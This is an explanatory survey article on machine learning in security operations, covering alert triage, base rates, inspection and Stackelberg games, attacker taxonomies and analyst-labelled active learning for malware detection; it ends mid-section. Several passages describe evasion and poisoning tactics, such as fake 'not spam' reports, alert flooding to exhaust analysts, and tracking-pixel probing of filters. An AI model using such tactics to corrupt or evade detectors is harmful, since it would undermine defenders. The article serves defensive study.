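# Analyst feedback and game theory in machine learning for security

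## How learning systems and analysts detect attacks together

Security teams use machine learning, programs that learn patterns from past data, to find spam, malicious software, payment fraud and network intrusions. A detector is a program that scores how likely each event, such as an email, a payment or a network connection, is to be malicious. Trained analysts investigate suspicious events and decide whether they are attacks. Attackers may adapt in response. Passive attackers do not try to avoid detection, semi-aggressive attackers change an attack to get past the detector, and aggressive attackers also try to corrupt or disable the detection system.

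Jiang, Nagra and Ahammad's *SoK* (2016) surveyed research on machine learning in security from 2008 to early 2016. About half of the papers it counted used labelled examples to train detectors against passive attackers. Only two papers fed people's verdicts back into the learning system, and both assumed passive attackers. Three papers treated learning as a game between defender and attacker. Based on these few papers, Jiang and colleagues argued that researchers should further explore human feedback and game theory to deal with "active and unpredictable adversaries".

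### From an event to a response

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's computers and responds to attacks on them. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at one such centre, a nine-person team at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. They also reconstructed an intrusion there, in which an attacker reached a server through a misconfigured database at 03:42 on 10 November 2021. Two minutes later the attacker downloaded three files to the server, at least one of them malicious, and then used it to probe other machines, including a scan of at least 250 outside hosts.

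The centre's network monitor, which is the data source, logs the connections made during that scan. A feature extractor turns the logs into numbers or categories that a program can use, such as how many machines the server contacted in the past hour and on which port. A learned detector would combine these features into a score, perhaps 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the operators have set a threshold of 0.9, the scan becomes an alert.

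The Illinois monitor used predefined rules instead of learned scores. A rule combines the score and the threshold into a single yes-or-no test. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) describes a rule as a standing query that runs against every log record and adds an alert to an analyst's queue for each match.

The next step is triage, the first decision on whether to close an alert or pass it on for investigation. Software can do some of this work. From 2020, the Illinois centre let a router automatically block the addresses behind some alerts in real time. According to *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), some centres apply machine learning again at this stage to classify, rank or group alerts. In response to the 2021 intrusion, analysts cut off traffic to and from the server, confirmed that the download was malicious and suspended related servers. In late December they restored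 a copy of the server for forensic work and shut the machine down. Yang and colleagues tie about 1,100 alerts to this attack, 1,069 of them from a single run of login attempts. Investigations after successful attacks at the Illinois centre took 53 days on average and were done mostly by hand.

Analysts' findings can also return to the start of the pipeline, either as verdicts on events, which the detector can learn from, or as changes to the rules and lists of known good and bad behaviour that Jiang and colleagues call the knowledge base.

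### Measuring errors when attacks are rare

Suppose an organisation records 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious events | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless events | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the system catches, here 99 out of 100. The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags, here 9,999 out of 999,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks, here 99 out of 10,098, or just under 1%. An analyst who opens an alert at random will therefore find a harmless event about 99 times in 100.

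Precision is so low because harmless events outnumber attacks by nearly ten thousand to one. If π is the proportion of events that are malicious (the base rate), r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

When π is tiny, the false positive term is much larger than the true positive term unless f is tiny too. Overlooking this is the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000, conference version 1999), Axelsson applied the argument to a small installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even a detector with perfect recall would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Cutting recall to 70% lowered that share only to about 58%. Improving it therefore depends mostly on reducing false alarms.

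The analyst budget, the number of alerts the available analysts can investigate in a day, determines how low the false positive rate must be. Suppose the budget is 200. If 99 of those alerts are real, there is room for 101 false ones among the 999,900 benign events, a false positive rate of about 0.01%. That is a hundred times lower than the detector's 1%, yet half the alerts would still be false. Axelsson thought this would make most operators distrust the alarm, an early description of what security staff now call alert fatigue. The calculation also optimistically assumes that recall stays at 99%. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms usually misses some attacks too, because the same threshold applies to both.

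Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, uses a working figure of 12 alerts per analyst per hour. At that rate, 200 alerts are a day's work for about two people. He then considers a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, with a detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets (the small units in which networks carry data). The detector would produce over 440,000 false alerts an hour, and reviewing them would take nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. Judging packets one by one is close to the worst case, as he acknowledges, and systems that judge whole sessions face a smaller problem.

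Erbacher also criticizes how researchers report errors. Accuracy, the share of all events that a detector classifies correctly, can be misleading. The detector in the example above has an accuracy of 99%, but one that never flags anything would score 99.99%. The term "false alarm rate" is ambiguous. He found published papers using it for the false positive rate, for the share of alerts that are false, and even for the share of attacks missed. The example detector's false alarm rate is 1% under the first definition and 99% under the second.

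In real alert queues, it is also hard to decide what counts as an attack. The Illinois centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day, and Yang and colleagues could link 0.01% of them to successful compromises. At least 27% came from real attack attempts that failed. Another 49% were benign triggers, which correctly matched a suspicious pattern but had a legitimate business explanation. Precision is therefore about 0.01% if only successful attacks count, and at least 27% if failed attempts count too. Practitioners interviewed by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic also attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers. It is hard for a detector to learn to ignore these using only network data, because recognising them often depends on an analyst's knowledge of the organisation.

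### Two ways to learn, and the assumption behind them

Supervised learning starts from past events that people have labelled as malicious or harmless. A training algorithm searches for a model, or rule for turning features into a prediction, that reproduces those labels with as few serious errors as possible. The model then scores new events. A spam filter, for example, can be trained on messages that users marked as junk. Supervised learning is good at recognising attacks that resemble labelled ones. Its weakness in security is that it needs labels, which take experts time to produce. Jiang and colleagues found that researchers repeatedly complained about this.

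Anomaly detection needs no examples of attacks. The system models the normal behaviour of a user, machine or network and flags large deviations. It can therefore catch a new kind of attack, or a thief using a stolen password in a way the owner never would. But unusual behaviour is often innocent, which increases false positives. Axelsson noted that an attacker may also gradually train the system to treat illegitimate activity as normal.

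Both methods assume that future data will resemble the training data. Statisticians call this assumption stationarity, meaning that training events and later events come from the same probability distribution. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, in *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning*, regard the assumption as the key to traditional machine learning, because it allows a model fitted to one set of examples to predict another.

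A learned detector can break when people change jobs, companies install new software or traffic grows. Such ordinary change is called drift. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran describe a small case from a public collection of detection rules. One rule raised an alert when an account deleted or disabled important scheduled tasks on a Windows machine. Upgrades of Microsoft's Defender antivirus software removed such tasks and added them back, so every upgrade set off an alert. The rule was hand-written, but a learned detector trained before the upgrades could fail in the same way.

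Attackers who adapt also break the assumption that new data will resemble the training data, and they are a worse problem for the defender than drift. Malware authors disguise their code so it no longer looks like the training samples, and spammers can send test messages to a filter to learn what gets through. A model retrained on recent data has a fair chance of catching up with drift because drift isn't deliberate, but an attacker looks for whatever the retrained model still misses. The errors therefore concentrate among the malicious events the defender most needs to catch.

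Three designs address this. A fully automated classifier learns from training data and then decides on each event without human review. Its operators retrain it to keep up with change. Human-in-the-loop learning uses people's verdicts on the system's decisions to update its models or rules. The maintainer of the Windows rule did this in its simplest form by adding an exclusion for changes made by machine accounts. Game-theoretic learning trains a model on the assumption that an opponent with their own goals will respond to it. An organisation can combine these designs, for instance by using a game-theoretic model to decide which alerts its analysts should read.

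### An inspection game

Game theory studies decisions in which each side's result depends on what the other side does. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) defines inspection games as games between an inspector with limited resources and someone with an incentive to break the rules. In the small version below, the players are an analyst, who decides whether to inspect a server's logs on a given day, and an intruder, who decides whether to attack the server. The numbers are their payoffs, the value each places on an outcome, with the analyst's first.

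| | Intruder attacks | Intruder stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst inspects | −1, −4 | −1, 0 |
| Analyst does not inspect | −10, +1 | 0, 0 |

The analyst loses 1 for each inspection, whether or not it finds an attack, and 10 for each missed attack. The intruder gains 1 from an undetected attack and loses 4 if caught.

A best response is the choice that serves a player best, given what the other player does. If the intruder attacks, the analyst should inspect. If the analyst inspects, the intruder should stay away, which makes inspection a waste of effort. Once the analyst stops inspecting, the intruder should attack again. Because of this cycle, no pair of fixed choices in this table is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. The same cycle appears in a sensor network model in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*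 (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where a defender with one perfect sensor must guard two separate routes.

The solution is a mixed strategy, in which each player picks among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Each player's probabilities must make the other's actions equally good. If the analyst inspects with probability p, the intruder's expected payoff from attacking is −4p + (1 − p), which equals the payoff of zero from staying away when p = 0.2. If the intruder attacks with probability q, the analyst loses 10q on average by not inspecting and 1 by inspecting, and these are equal when q = 0.1. So the analyst inspects on 20% of days, the intruder attacks on 10%, and the analyst loses 1 a day on average.

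The inspection rate depends on the intruder's payoffs, and the attack rate depends on the analyst's. If a missed attack caused a loss of 100 instead of 10, the analyst would still inspect on a fifth of days, but attacks would fall to one day in a hundred. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives a similar rule for ticket checks on public transport, where the probability of inspection should equal the fare divided by the fine. Munich's actual figures came close to this, but the city treasurer complained that the inspectors recovered only about half their cost. Avenhaus suspected that the checks were not truly random because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors.

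So far the players have moved at the same time. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other responds after seeing that choice. Suppose the analyst credibly announces inspections on 21% of days, picked at random. An attack is then worth 0.79 − 0.84 = −0.05 to the intruder, who does better to stay away. The analyst's average loss drops from 1 to 0.21, with almost the same inspection rate as before. The gain comes from the commitment, because without it the analyst would be tempted to stop inspecting as soon as the attacks stopped, and the intruder would know it.

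The intruder must know the probabilities but not the analyst's choice for that day. If the analyst had to reveal each day's choice in advance, the best policy would be to inspect every day, at a cost of 1. Lin and colleagues separate these two cases for the same reason. In the standard account, given in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016), a defender has to choose a course of action every day, so an attacker who watches for long enough can estimate the probabilities.

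Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, describe software based on commitment that scheduled checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport and assigned US air marshals to flights. They also note that a leader who commits to a strategy never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium, provided that a follower who is indifferent between two replies picks the one that suits the leader. But the defender needs to know the attacker's payoffs to compute this strategy, and in practice generally does not know them exactly.

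Game-theoretic learning applies these ideas to detectors. The defender chooses a model, the attacker chooses how to modify the attack, and the payoffs reflect the defender's losses from errors and the attacker's losses from disguising the attack. An email provider that releases a spam filter in effect moves first, because spammers can probe the filter before they send in bulk. Zhou and colleagues review models in which the defender moves first, the attacker moves first, or both move at once.

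## Passive, semi-aggressive and aggressive attackers

Jiang and colleagues grouped attackers by threat model, a paper's account of what its attacker wants, knows and can do. In their definitions, passive attackers make no attempt to evade detection and behave as the threat model describes. Semi-aggressive attackers know something about the detector and only try to evade it. Active attackers have the same knowledge and try to evade detection, but also try to "poison, mislead, or thwart detection". Jiang and colleagues use "active" in the definitions and tables, but "semi-aggressive and aggressive attackers" in the forecast at the end of the survey. They never define "aggressive" separately, so it almost certainly means the same as "active".

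An attacker knows something about the detector, in their sense, if they have at least one of five kinds of information:

- the learning algorithm;
- the features it uses;
- its parameters, the numbers that training sets inside the model;
- the data used for training and evaluation, labelled or not;
- feedback from the detector's decisions, such as whether a test message reached the inbox.

This requirement is easy to meet. A spammer with a free email account has the last of the five kinds of information, and an insider with a copy of the filter may have all five, but both are semi-aggressive if they only try to get mail through.

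Researchers disagree about how much a defender should assume an attacker knows. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) assumes that the attacker knows the training algorithm and often something about the training data, on the grounds that it is better to overestimate an attacker than underestimate one. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) considers it pessimistic in most cases to assume a fully informed attacker, since email and credit card companies do not disclose their defences. A detector built for the worst possible attacker may do less well against the attackers it meets.

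### What the survey counted

Jiang and colleagues reviewed the proceedings of the six highest-ranked security conferences from 2008 to early 2016, leaving out two cryptography conferences that had no relevant papers. They added KDD, a data mining conference, for 2008 to 2015, and a few selected papers from other venues. The table gives the number of papers for each type of attacker and each type of learning. Semi-supervised learning uses both labelled and unlabelled data, and unsupervised learning uses no labels.

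| Attacker | Supervised | Semi-supervised | Unsupervised | Human-in-the-loop | Game theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 58 | 7 | 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Semi-aggressive | 18 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Aggressive ("active") | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The rows add up to 91, 26 and 2, so about three-quarters of the papers assumed an attacker who does not adapt. Both human-in-the-loop papers are in that group, so no results in the survey supported the forecast that analysts' feedback would help against attackers who adapt.

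These figures describe what researchers assumed, which may differ from what defenders faced. They are also rough. One of the two human-in-the-loop papers appears to be *Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild*, by Sculley and colleagues (2011), and dishonest advertisers are an odd fit for the passive group. Jiang and colleagues note a human feedback loop in a 2010 system that sorted malware into families, but they count no human-in-the-loop work on malware. Their two overview tables are also inconsistent about aggressive attackers. One lists unsupervised malware research there, presumably because of a 2014 paper by Biggio and colleagues on poisoning malware clustering, while the other, reproduced above, has a zero in that cell.

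### Evasion, poisoning and neighbouring terms

Researchers commonly divide attacks on detectors into evasion, which means changing an attack so that a trained detector classifies it as harmless, and poisoning, which means corrupting the data or labels from which a detector learns. Barreno and colleagues use three independent distinctions, which give eight classes. Causative attacks influence training, while exploratory attacks leave training alone and exploit errors that the detector already makes. Integrity attacks get something harmful past the detector, while availability attacks make it block harmless things, as when a merchant wants a competitor's sales traffic treated as an intrusion. An attack may also be targeted at one particular input or indiscriminate.

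| Attacker in the 2016 survey | What the attacker does | Class in Barreno and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Attacks without regard to the detector | None |
| Semi-aggressive | Evades the detector | Exploratory, integrity |
| Aggressive | Poisons the training data or labels | Causative, integrity or availability |
| Aggressive | Overloads or disables detection without touching training | Mostly exploratory, availability |

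Aggressive attackers are thus a broader group than poisoners. The survey has no counterpart to the distinction between targeted and indiscriminate attacks.

The terms "availability" and "integrity" are easy to misread in this literature. Jiang and colleagues class spam as an attack on availability because unwanted messages clog the systems that receive them. Barreno and colleagues class spam that slips past a filter as an attack on integrity because they are describing the filter's error, not the spam's effect on the mailbox.

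"Aggressive" can also describe how far an attacker alters the data. *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues, 2012) compares a "free-range" attacker, who may corrupt data arbitrarily, with a restrained one, who is penalized for large changes. A spammer who rewrites every word of a message is very aggressive in this sense, but only semi-aggressive in the survey's sense as long as he doesn't tamper with the filter's training. An attacker who submits a few false reports to corrupt the filter is aggressive in the survey's sense, even though he changes very little data. The 2012 paper also calls an adversary "active" if he tries to avoid detection.

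### Three hard cases

A spammer can open accounts with an email provider, send his own spam to them and mark it as "not spam". If the provider retrains its filter on users' reports, he is corrupting its labels, which makes him an aggressive attacker even if he never changes a word of the message. He only needs to know that the filter is trained on reports. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, calls this kind of attempt to pollute training data model skewing, and in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) he describes it as the most common kind of poisoning his team observed. The same clicks would achieve nothing against a filter that ignores users' reports, so human-in-the-loop learning gives attackers an opening that a detector with fixed training data does not.

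An intruder can use up the analyst budget by triggering thousands of harmless alerts, without corrupting any data or stopping the detector from working as designed. Suppose analysts can investigate 200 alerts a day and normally receive 200, one of which comes from the real intrusion. If the intruder triggers another 3,800 and the analysts choose at random, their chance of opening the real one falls from 100% to 5%. This is an attempt to thwart detection, so the intruder is aggressive. Barreno and colleagues class a similar act, flooding someone's inbox, as an exploratory attack on availability. Here, though, the intruder wants to get one attack through, which is an integrity goal. If the detector is later retrained on the analysts' hurried verdicts, the flood may poison it too.

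The hardest attacker to classify is a fraudster who probes the detector but doesn't change his behavior. Suppose he makes small purchases with stolen cards, notes which cards the bank declines, and then spends exactly as he had planned. He is passive under the survey's definitions, because a semi-aggressive attacker must both get feedback from the detector and try to evade it. But if he discards the declined cards and uses only the others, "semi-aggressive" fits him better. He still disguises no individual purchase, but choosing among attacks in this way is evasion, and the bank now faces a different mix of fraud from the one its detector learned from.

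Probing can greatly help an attacker who acts on the results. The news site 150sec describes spammers who put a tracking pixel in each message. This tiny image loads from the sender's server when someone opens the message, so by sending thousands of variants, the spammers learned which ones reached the inbox. With this feedback, they needed fewer than thirty extra words to get a message through, whereas without it they often needed hundreds and might still fail. 150sec calls guessing without feedback "passive" and testing with feedback "active", but both kinds of spammer are semi-aggressive in the survey's terms.

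### The spam games filed under "active"

Two of the survey's three games concern spam, and Jiang and colleagues present them as learning against active attackers. By their definitions, these would be games in which spammers poison or otherwise undermine the filter.

Brückner and Scheffer's *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (2011) models evasion rather than poisoning. An email provider first commits to a filter. The senders, whom the model treats as a single player, observe the filter and change their future messages, with a penalty that grows with the size of the change. They cannot alter the training messages, which date from before the game. The mathematics includes an altered copy of the training sample, which can be mistaken for poisoning, but the copy is the provider's estimate of how mail will change once the filter is in use. Brückner and Scheffer warn against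 confusing this estimate with the future messages themselves.

The other spam game comes from *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade and colleagues, 2013). The learner predicts a number instead of a yes-or-no label and is uncertain about the adversary's aims. The adversary has "some control over the data generation process", which could include poisoning. However, *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (2019) describes adversarial regression as a game in which the data generator modifies inputs at application time, after the learner has trained its model. By that description, this is also an evasion game.

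Both spam games therefore belong with semi-aggressive attackers. The only remaining candidate for an aggressive attacker is a 2012 game about denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers flood a service with traffic. Jiang and colleagues count it as semi-aggressive in one table but list its topic under both types in the other. So at most one game in the survey deals with an aggressive attacker, and apparently none deals with poisoning. The forecast about game theory was supported by some research on evasion but almost none on attackers who corrupt the learning system.

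### Which attackers defenders meet

Many academic attacks use the gradient of a detector, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input would most affect the score. Computing it requires detailed knowledge of the model. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) explain why the method transfers poorly from images to security. An attacker can slightly change the colour of any pixel and still have a valid image, but malware has to keep working after it is changed. An instruction can't be changed slightly, and replacing one that writes a file with one that reads a file makes the program do something else.

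Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence that criminals use such methods. They found no case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures and harms. They also obtained data from a security company that used deep learning to detect phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the company's detector could not confidently classify 9,000 samples, which experts had to sort by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data.

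Two researchers also tried to infer the attackers' tactics from 100 phishing pages that had evaded the detector. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reprints their results, which include tricks that attackers have known for decades: cropping on 20 pages, a missing logo on 13, background patterns on 8 and masking on 3.

This evidence supports the paper's title, with some reservations. Only the attackers could confirm what they were trying to do. A page unlike the training data may be a new scam by a passive attacker, one who never thought about the detector. The sample also came from pages about which the detector was uncertain, so it would not include an attacker skilled enough to earn a confident "harmless" score. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that they could not yet prove the point.

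Their explanation is that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, while researchers tend to measure cost by the number of queries, or test inputs, that an attack needs. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their own expertise, so the query counts left out the cost of their time. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning and defences to them, published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found only three that gave any cost in money.

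An attacker who has calculated how to fool a learned model usually has to get past other defences too. Facebook's spam defence has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The outer layers block large-scale attacks, including mass querying, and few events reach the deep learning model at the bottom. Gmail combines a reputation system, a large linear classifier and a deep learning model, according to Bursztein.

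Newer studies mostly agree. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) examines detectors that compare a page's appearance with that of well-known brands' pages. Removing the logo is enough to defeat the ones that identify brands by logo. *One Detector Fits All* (2025), a study of software packages, is more informative because it compares laboratory attacks with real ones. Its researchers disguised malicious code in ways that worked very well against existing detectors, then trained a detector on disguised examples. The extra training brought only a small gain on live packages, since real malicious packages used these disguises "only to a limited extent".

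On network intrusion, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients, and adds no new observations. It argues that outsiders have no access to a deployed model's gradients and cannot easily query the system, and that changing traffic without any knowledge of the model is more practical.

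Evidence about aggressive attackers is thinner. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations and asked which attack would affect them most. Ten chose poisoning and two chose adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a trained model. These answers reflect worry, and the interviewers suspected that some of it came from the fame of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post abuse. One security analyst thought attacks on machine learning seemed "futuristic" compared with phishing and malware. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models. Defenders without such tools might not notice a poisoned model, so a lack of reported cases is weak evidence that poisoning is rare.

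## Analyst verdicts as training data

An analyst's verdict on an alert is also a label, so the most direct way to use it is to add the event to the training data and retrain the detector. A system can also keep its detectors unchanged and adjust how much each one counts towards the final score. Some newer systems store verdicts as written instructions for a language model. Teams have very few verdicts compared with the number of events, so researchers have mostly studied which events analysts should label.

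### The active learning loop

Active learning is supervised learning in which the algorithm chooses the examples that people label. In security it usually works as follows:

1. The current model scores new events.
2. A selection rule picks some of them, up to the analyst budget.
3. Analysts investigate those events and label each one malicious or harmless.
4. The operators retrain the model with the new labels, and the loop starts again.

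A common selection rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the events with the least certain predictions. If a model assigns probability s to an event being malicious, the uncertainty is 1 − max(s, 1 − s). A payment with a score of 0.97 has an uncertainty of 0.03, and one with a score of 0.52 has an uncertainty of 0.48. Investigating the 0.97 payment will probably just confirm the prediction, but a verdict on the 0.52 payment helps the model separate fraud from ordinary spending.

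Other systems show analysts the events with the highest scores, because those are the most likely to be attacks. This catches more attacks straight away but yields many labels that the model could have predicted. A system can also pick the events that least resemble its training data, to look for new kinds of attack, but events from new software and new customers also differ from that data. Random selection does not use the model. In the earlier example of an organisation with 100 malicious events in a million, 200 random picks a day would turn up an attack about once in fifty days.

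### Reviewers in malware detection

Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015), in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, measured how much a small number of expert reviews could improve a detector. They used 1.1 million files submitted between January 2012 and June 2014 to VirusTotal, a website that runs dozens of antivirus products on each file. They trained a model on the files from 2012, then retrained it every week and tested each version on the following week's files.

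Miller and colleagues' system labels a file malicious if antivirus products already detect it, since those products rarely flag harmless files, or if its own model scores the file above a high threshold. Reviewers get the highest-scoring files that remain, up to the daily budget, and the rest enter the training data as harmless. Because harmless is the default label, a review changes a file's label only when it finds malware, so the system sends reviewers the most suspicious files instead of the most uncertain ones. Harmless verdicts still have some effect, since training gives them extra weight.

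With a false positive rate of 0.5%, recall was 72% without reviewers, 77% with 10 reviews a day and 89% with 80. The first ten daily reviews each added about half a percentage point, and the next seventy about a sixth of a point. More than 80 would have added little, because the detector already performed almost as well as one trained with correct labels for every file. At a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%, uncertainty sampling with the same budget had a recall 17 points lower, although this gap reflects all of the changes that Miller and colleagues made, not just the selection rule.

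The budget of 80 reviews a day covered roughly one file in fifteen in this dataset, but the antivirus company McAfee was receiving over 300,000 files a day at the time. Miller and colleagues expected the number of useful reviews to grow with the amount of training data. They simulated the reviewers, taking each verdict from how antivirus products labeled the file at least eight months after it first appeared. When they made the simulated reviewer miss 10% of malware and wrongly flag 5% of harmless files, recall with 80 reviews a day fell from 89% to 82%.

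### Android malware that changes every month

Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, ran a similar loop over a longer period. They collected about 320,000 Android apps from 2012 to 2018, a tenth of them malicious, and ordered them by when they appeared. A model trained on one year of apps had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.99, and six months later its score was 0.76. Without updates, the model missed an average of 38% of malware over the whole period.

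A simple linear classifier that received 200 new labels a month, for the apps it was least certain about, missed 14% of malware and wrongly flagged 0.86% of harmless apps. With the same number of labels, Chen and colleagues' method missed 9% of malware and wrongly flagged 0.48% of harmless apps.

Their method measures uncertainty by comparing apps with one another. A neural network called an encoder turns each app into a point in space. Training pulls harmless apps to within a distance m of each other, does the same for malicious apps from different families, and pulls apps from the same malware family closer still. It pushes malicious and harmless apps at least 2m apart. For a new app, the system predicts a label, finds the nearest training apps and checks how badly the prediction breaks these rules. With d for the distance to each neighbour, this part of the uncertainty score is

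average of max(0, d − m) over neighbours with the predicted label + average of max(0, 2m − d) over neighbours with the other label.

If m is 1 and the model predicts that an app is harmless, a known malicious app at a distance of 0.5 contributes 1.5 to the second average, and one at a distance of 3 contributes nothing. An app that lies between the two groups therefore gets a high score and goes to an analyst. Chen and colleagues call this score the pseudo loss and add the classifier's ordinary uncertainty to it.

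They also compared selection rules on the same classifier, with 200 labels a month, which isolates the effect of the rule.

| Which apps analysts label | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain | 11.87% | 0.45% | 0.915 |
| Least typical of the predicted class | 12.27% | 0.53% | 0.910 |
| Highest pseudo loss | 9.42% | 0.48% | 0.927 |

About half of the improvement over the linear classifier therefore came from the new model and the rest from the selection rule. The ordinary selection rules performed almost equally well, as in an earlier comparison on Windows malware that Chen and colleagues describe.

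Choosing unfamiliar apps for analysts to label can work badly if the measure of similarity is poor. CADE, an earlier method, picks the apps furthest from any known family. With a linear classifier and 50 labels a month, it missed 36% of malware and flagged 13% of harmless apps, while uncertainty sampling missed 17% and flagged 0.6%. Chen and colleagues found that CADE often placed new malware families among the harmless apps, because harmless apps made up most of the data. After they rebuilt CADE with a neural classifier that used the learned distances, it missed less malware than uncertainty sampling.

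The ransomware family Mecor shows how the choice of apps to label can matter. In June 2014, both the new method and the linear classifier missed every Mecor app, which made up 47% of all the malware they missed. The new method selected some Mecor apps for labelling that month, and its F1 score recovered from 0.83 to 0.94 in July. Uncertainty sampling with the linear classifier selected none, and its score stayed low for the rest of the year.

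The claim that the method cuts labelling work by a factor of eight depends on the F1 score chosen as the target. The new method reached 0.89 with 50 labels a month, while the best older methods needed 400. But the linear classifier reached 0.877 with 50, so the saving would have disappeared with a slightly lower target. On a second dataset, from 2019 to 2021, the new method had a much clearer lead, missing 28% of malware with 200 labels a month while the linear classifier missed 40%. However, raising the new method's monthly budget from 50 to 200 labels did not reduce the share of malware it missed on this dataset.

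Chen and colleagues also simulated their analysts with later VirusTotal results. For the second dataset, they counted an app as malicious only if more than 15 antivirus products flagged it and as harmless only if none did, which leaves out the ambiguous apps that would give a real analyst the most trouble. In *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*, Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2024) found another reason for inflated results. Many test apps had exactly the same features as an app in the training data, so a model could remember the answer. When they removed these apps, average performance fell for every model. The new method still performed best, but its lead shrank considerably on one of the two datasets.

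Some of the malware in these collections probably came from semi-aggressive attackers. *Trident* (2026) cites a finding that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools. But those developers were adapting to existing antivirus products, and recorded malware can't respond to the detector under test. These studies therefore measure how well labels help a model keep up with past changes, not how attackers would respond once such a model was protecting phones.

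### Label budgets under drift in 2025 and 2026

*Trident* describes active learning as the predominant answer to drift in malware detection, effective but resource-intensive. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) explains that labeling a program requires an expert to take it apart by hand or someone to run it in an isolated environment and watch what it does, and neither method scales to the number of new files.

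Much of the recent work therefore tries to get more from the same number of labels. *ADAPT* (2025) lets the model label new samples using its own confident predictions, which risks reinforcing its mistakes. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier Android detector, DroidEvolver, that quickly corrupted itself in this way. *ADAPT* reports significant improvements from self-labelling and says it can delay the effects of drift, but that labelled data may eventually become necessary. Adding active learning brought further gains, which the paper calls relatively modest. Choosing samples by uncertainty beat random selection for one of its models, a set of decision trees.

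*CITADEL* (2025) also combines a few expert labels with many unlabelled samples. It argues that researchers had not tested most earlier methods on large datasets with strong drift over long periods. This is a fair criticism of results based on a few years of apps.

McFadden, Foley and D'Onghia (2025), in *DRMD*, drop the separate selection rule. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to train a single policy that either classifies an app or sends it for manual labelling. The policy learns to recognise malware and, at the same time, to judge when a label is worth requesting. In tests on several years of Android malware, it handled drift better.

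*SEED* (2026) compares methods with budgets of 50 to 250 labels a month. When only part of the data had labels, Chen and colleagues' method did worse on a Windows dataset and on one of the Android datasets at every budget. On the Windows data, it fell behind CADE at detecting unseen malware with budgets of 50, 150 and 250. So a method's lead can depend on a supply of older labels that many organisations don't have. None of the earlier drift-adaptation methods reviewed in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* accounted for attackers who try to evade the updated model, which is a more basic problem for the 2016 forecast.

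### AI2

The malware studies begin with a year of labelled files, but many security teams start with hardly any labelled attacks. AI2, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the security company PatternEx, starts with anomaly detection and builds a supervised model from analysts' verdicts as they come in. In *AI2* (2016), Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues tested it on three months of logs from an enterprise platform, 3.6 billion lines. The attacks included customer account takeovers, new accounts opened with stolen credit cards, and promotional code abuse.

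The system turns the logs into 24 features per user, covering the 24 hours up to the user's latest activity. These include the amount spent, the number of locations the user logged in from and the shortest time between login and checkout. Adding up minute-by-minute records for millions of users would be slow, so the system also keeps hourly, daily and weekly totals. It then needs at most 83 records for a day's activity instead of 1,440.

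Three outlier detectors score each user:

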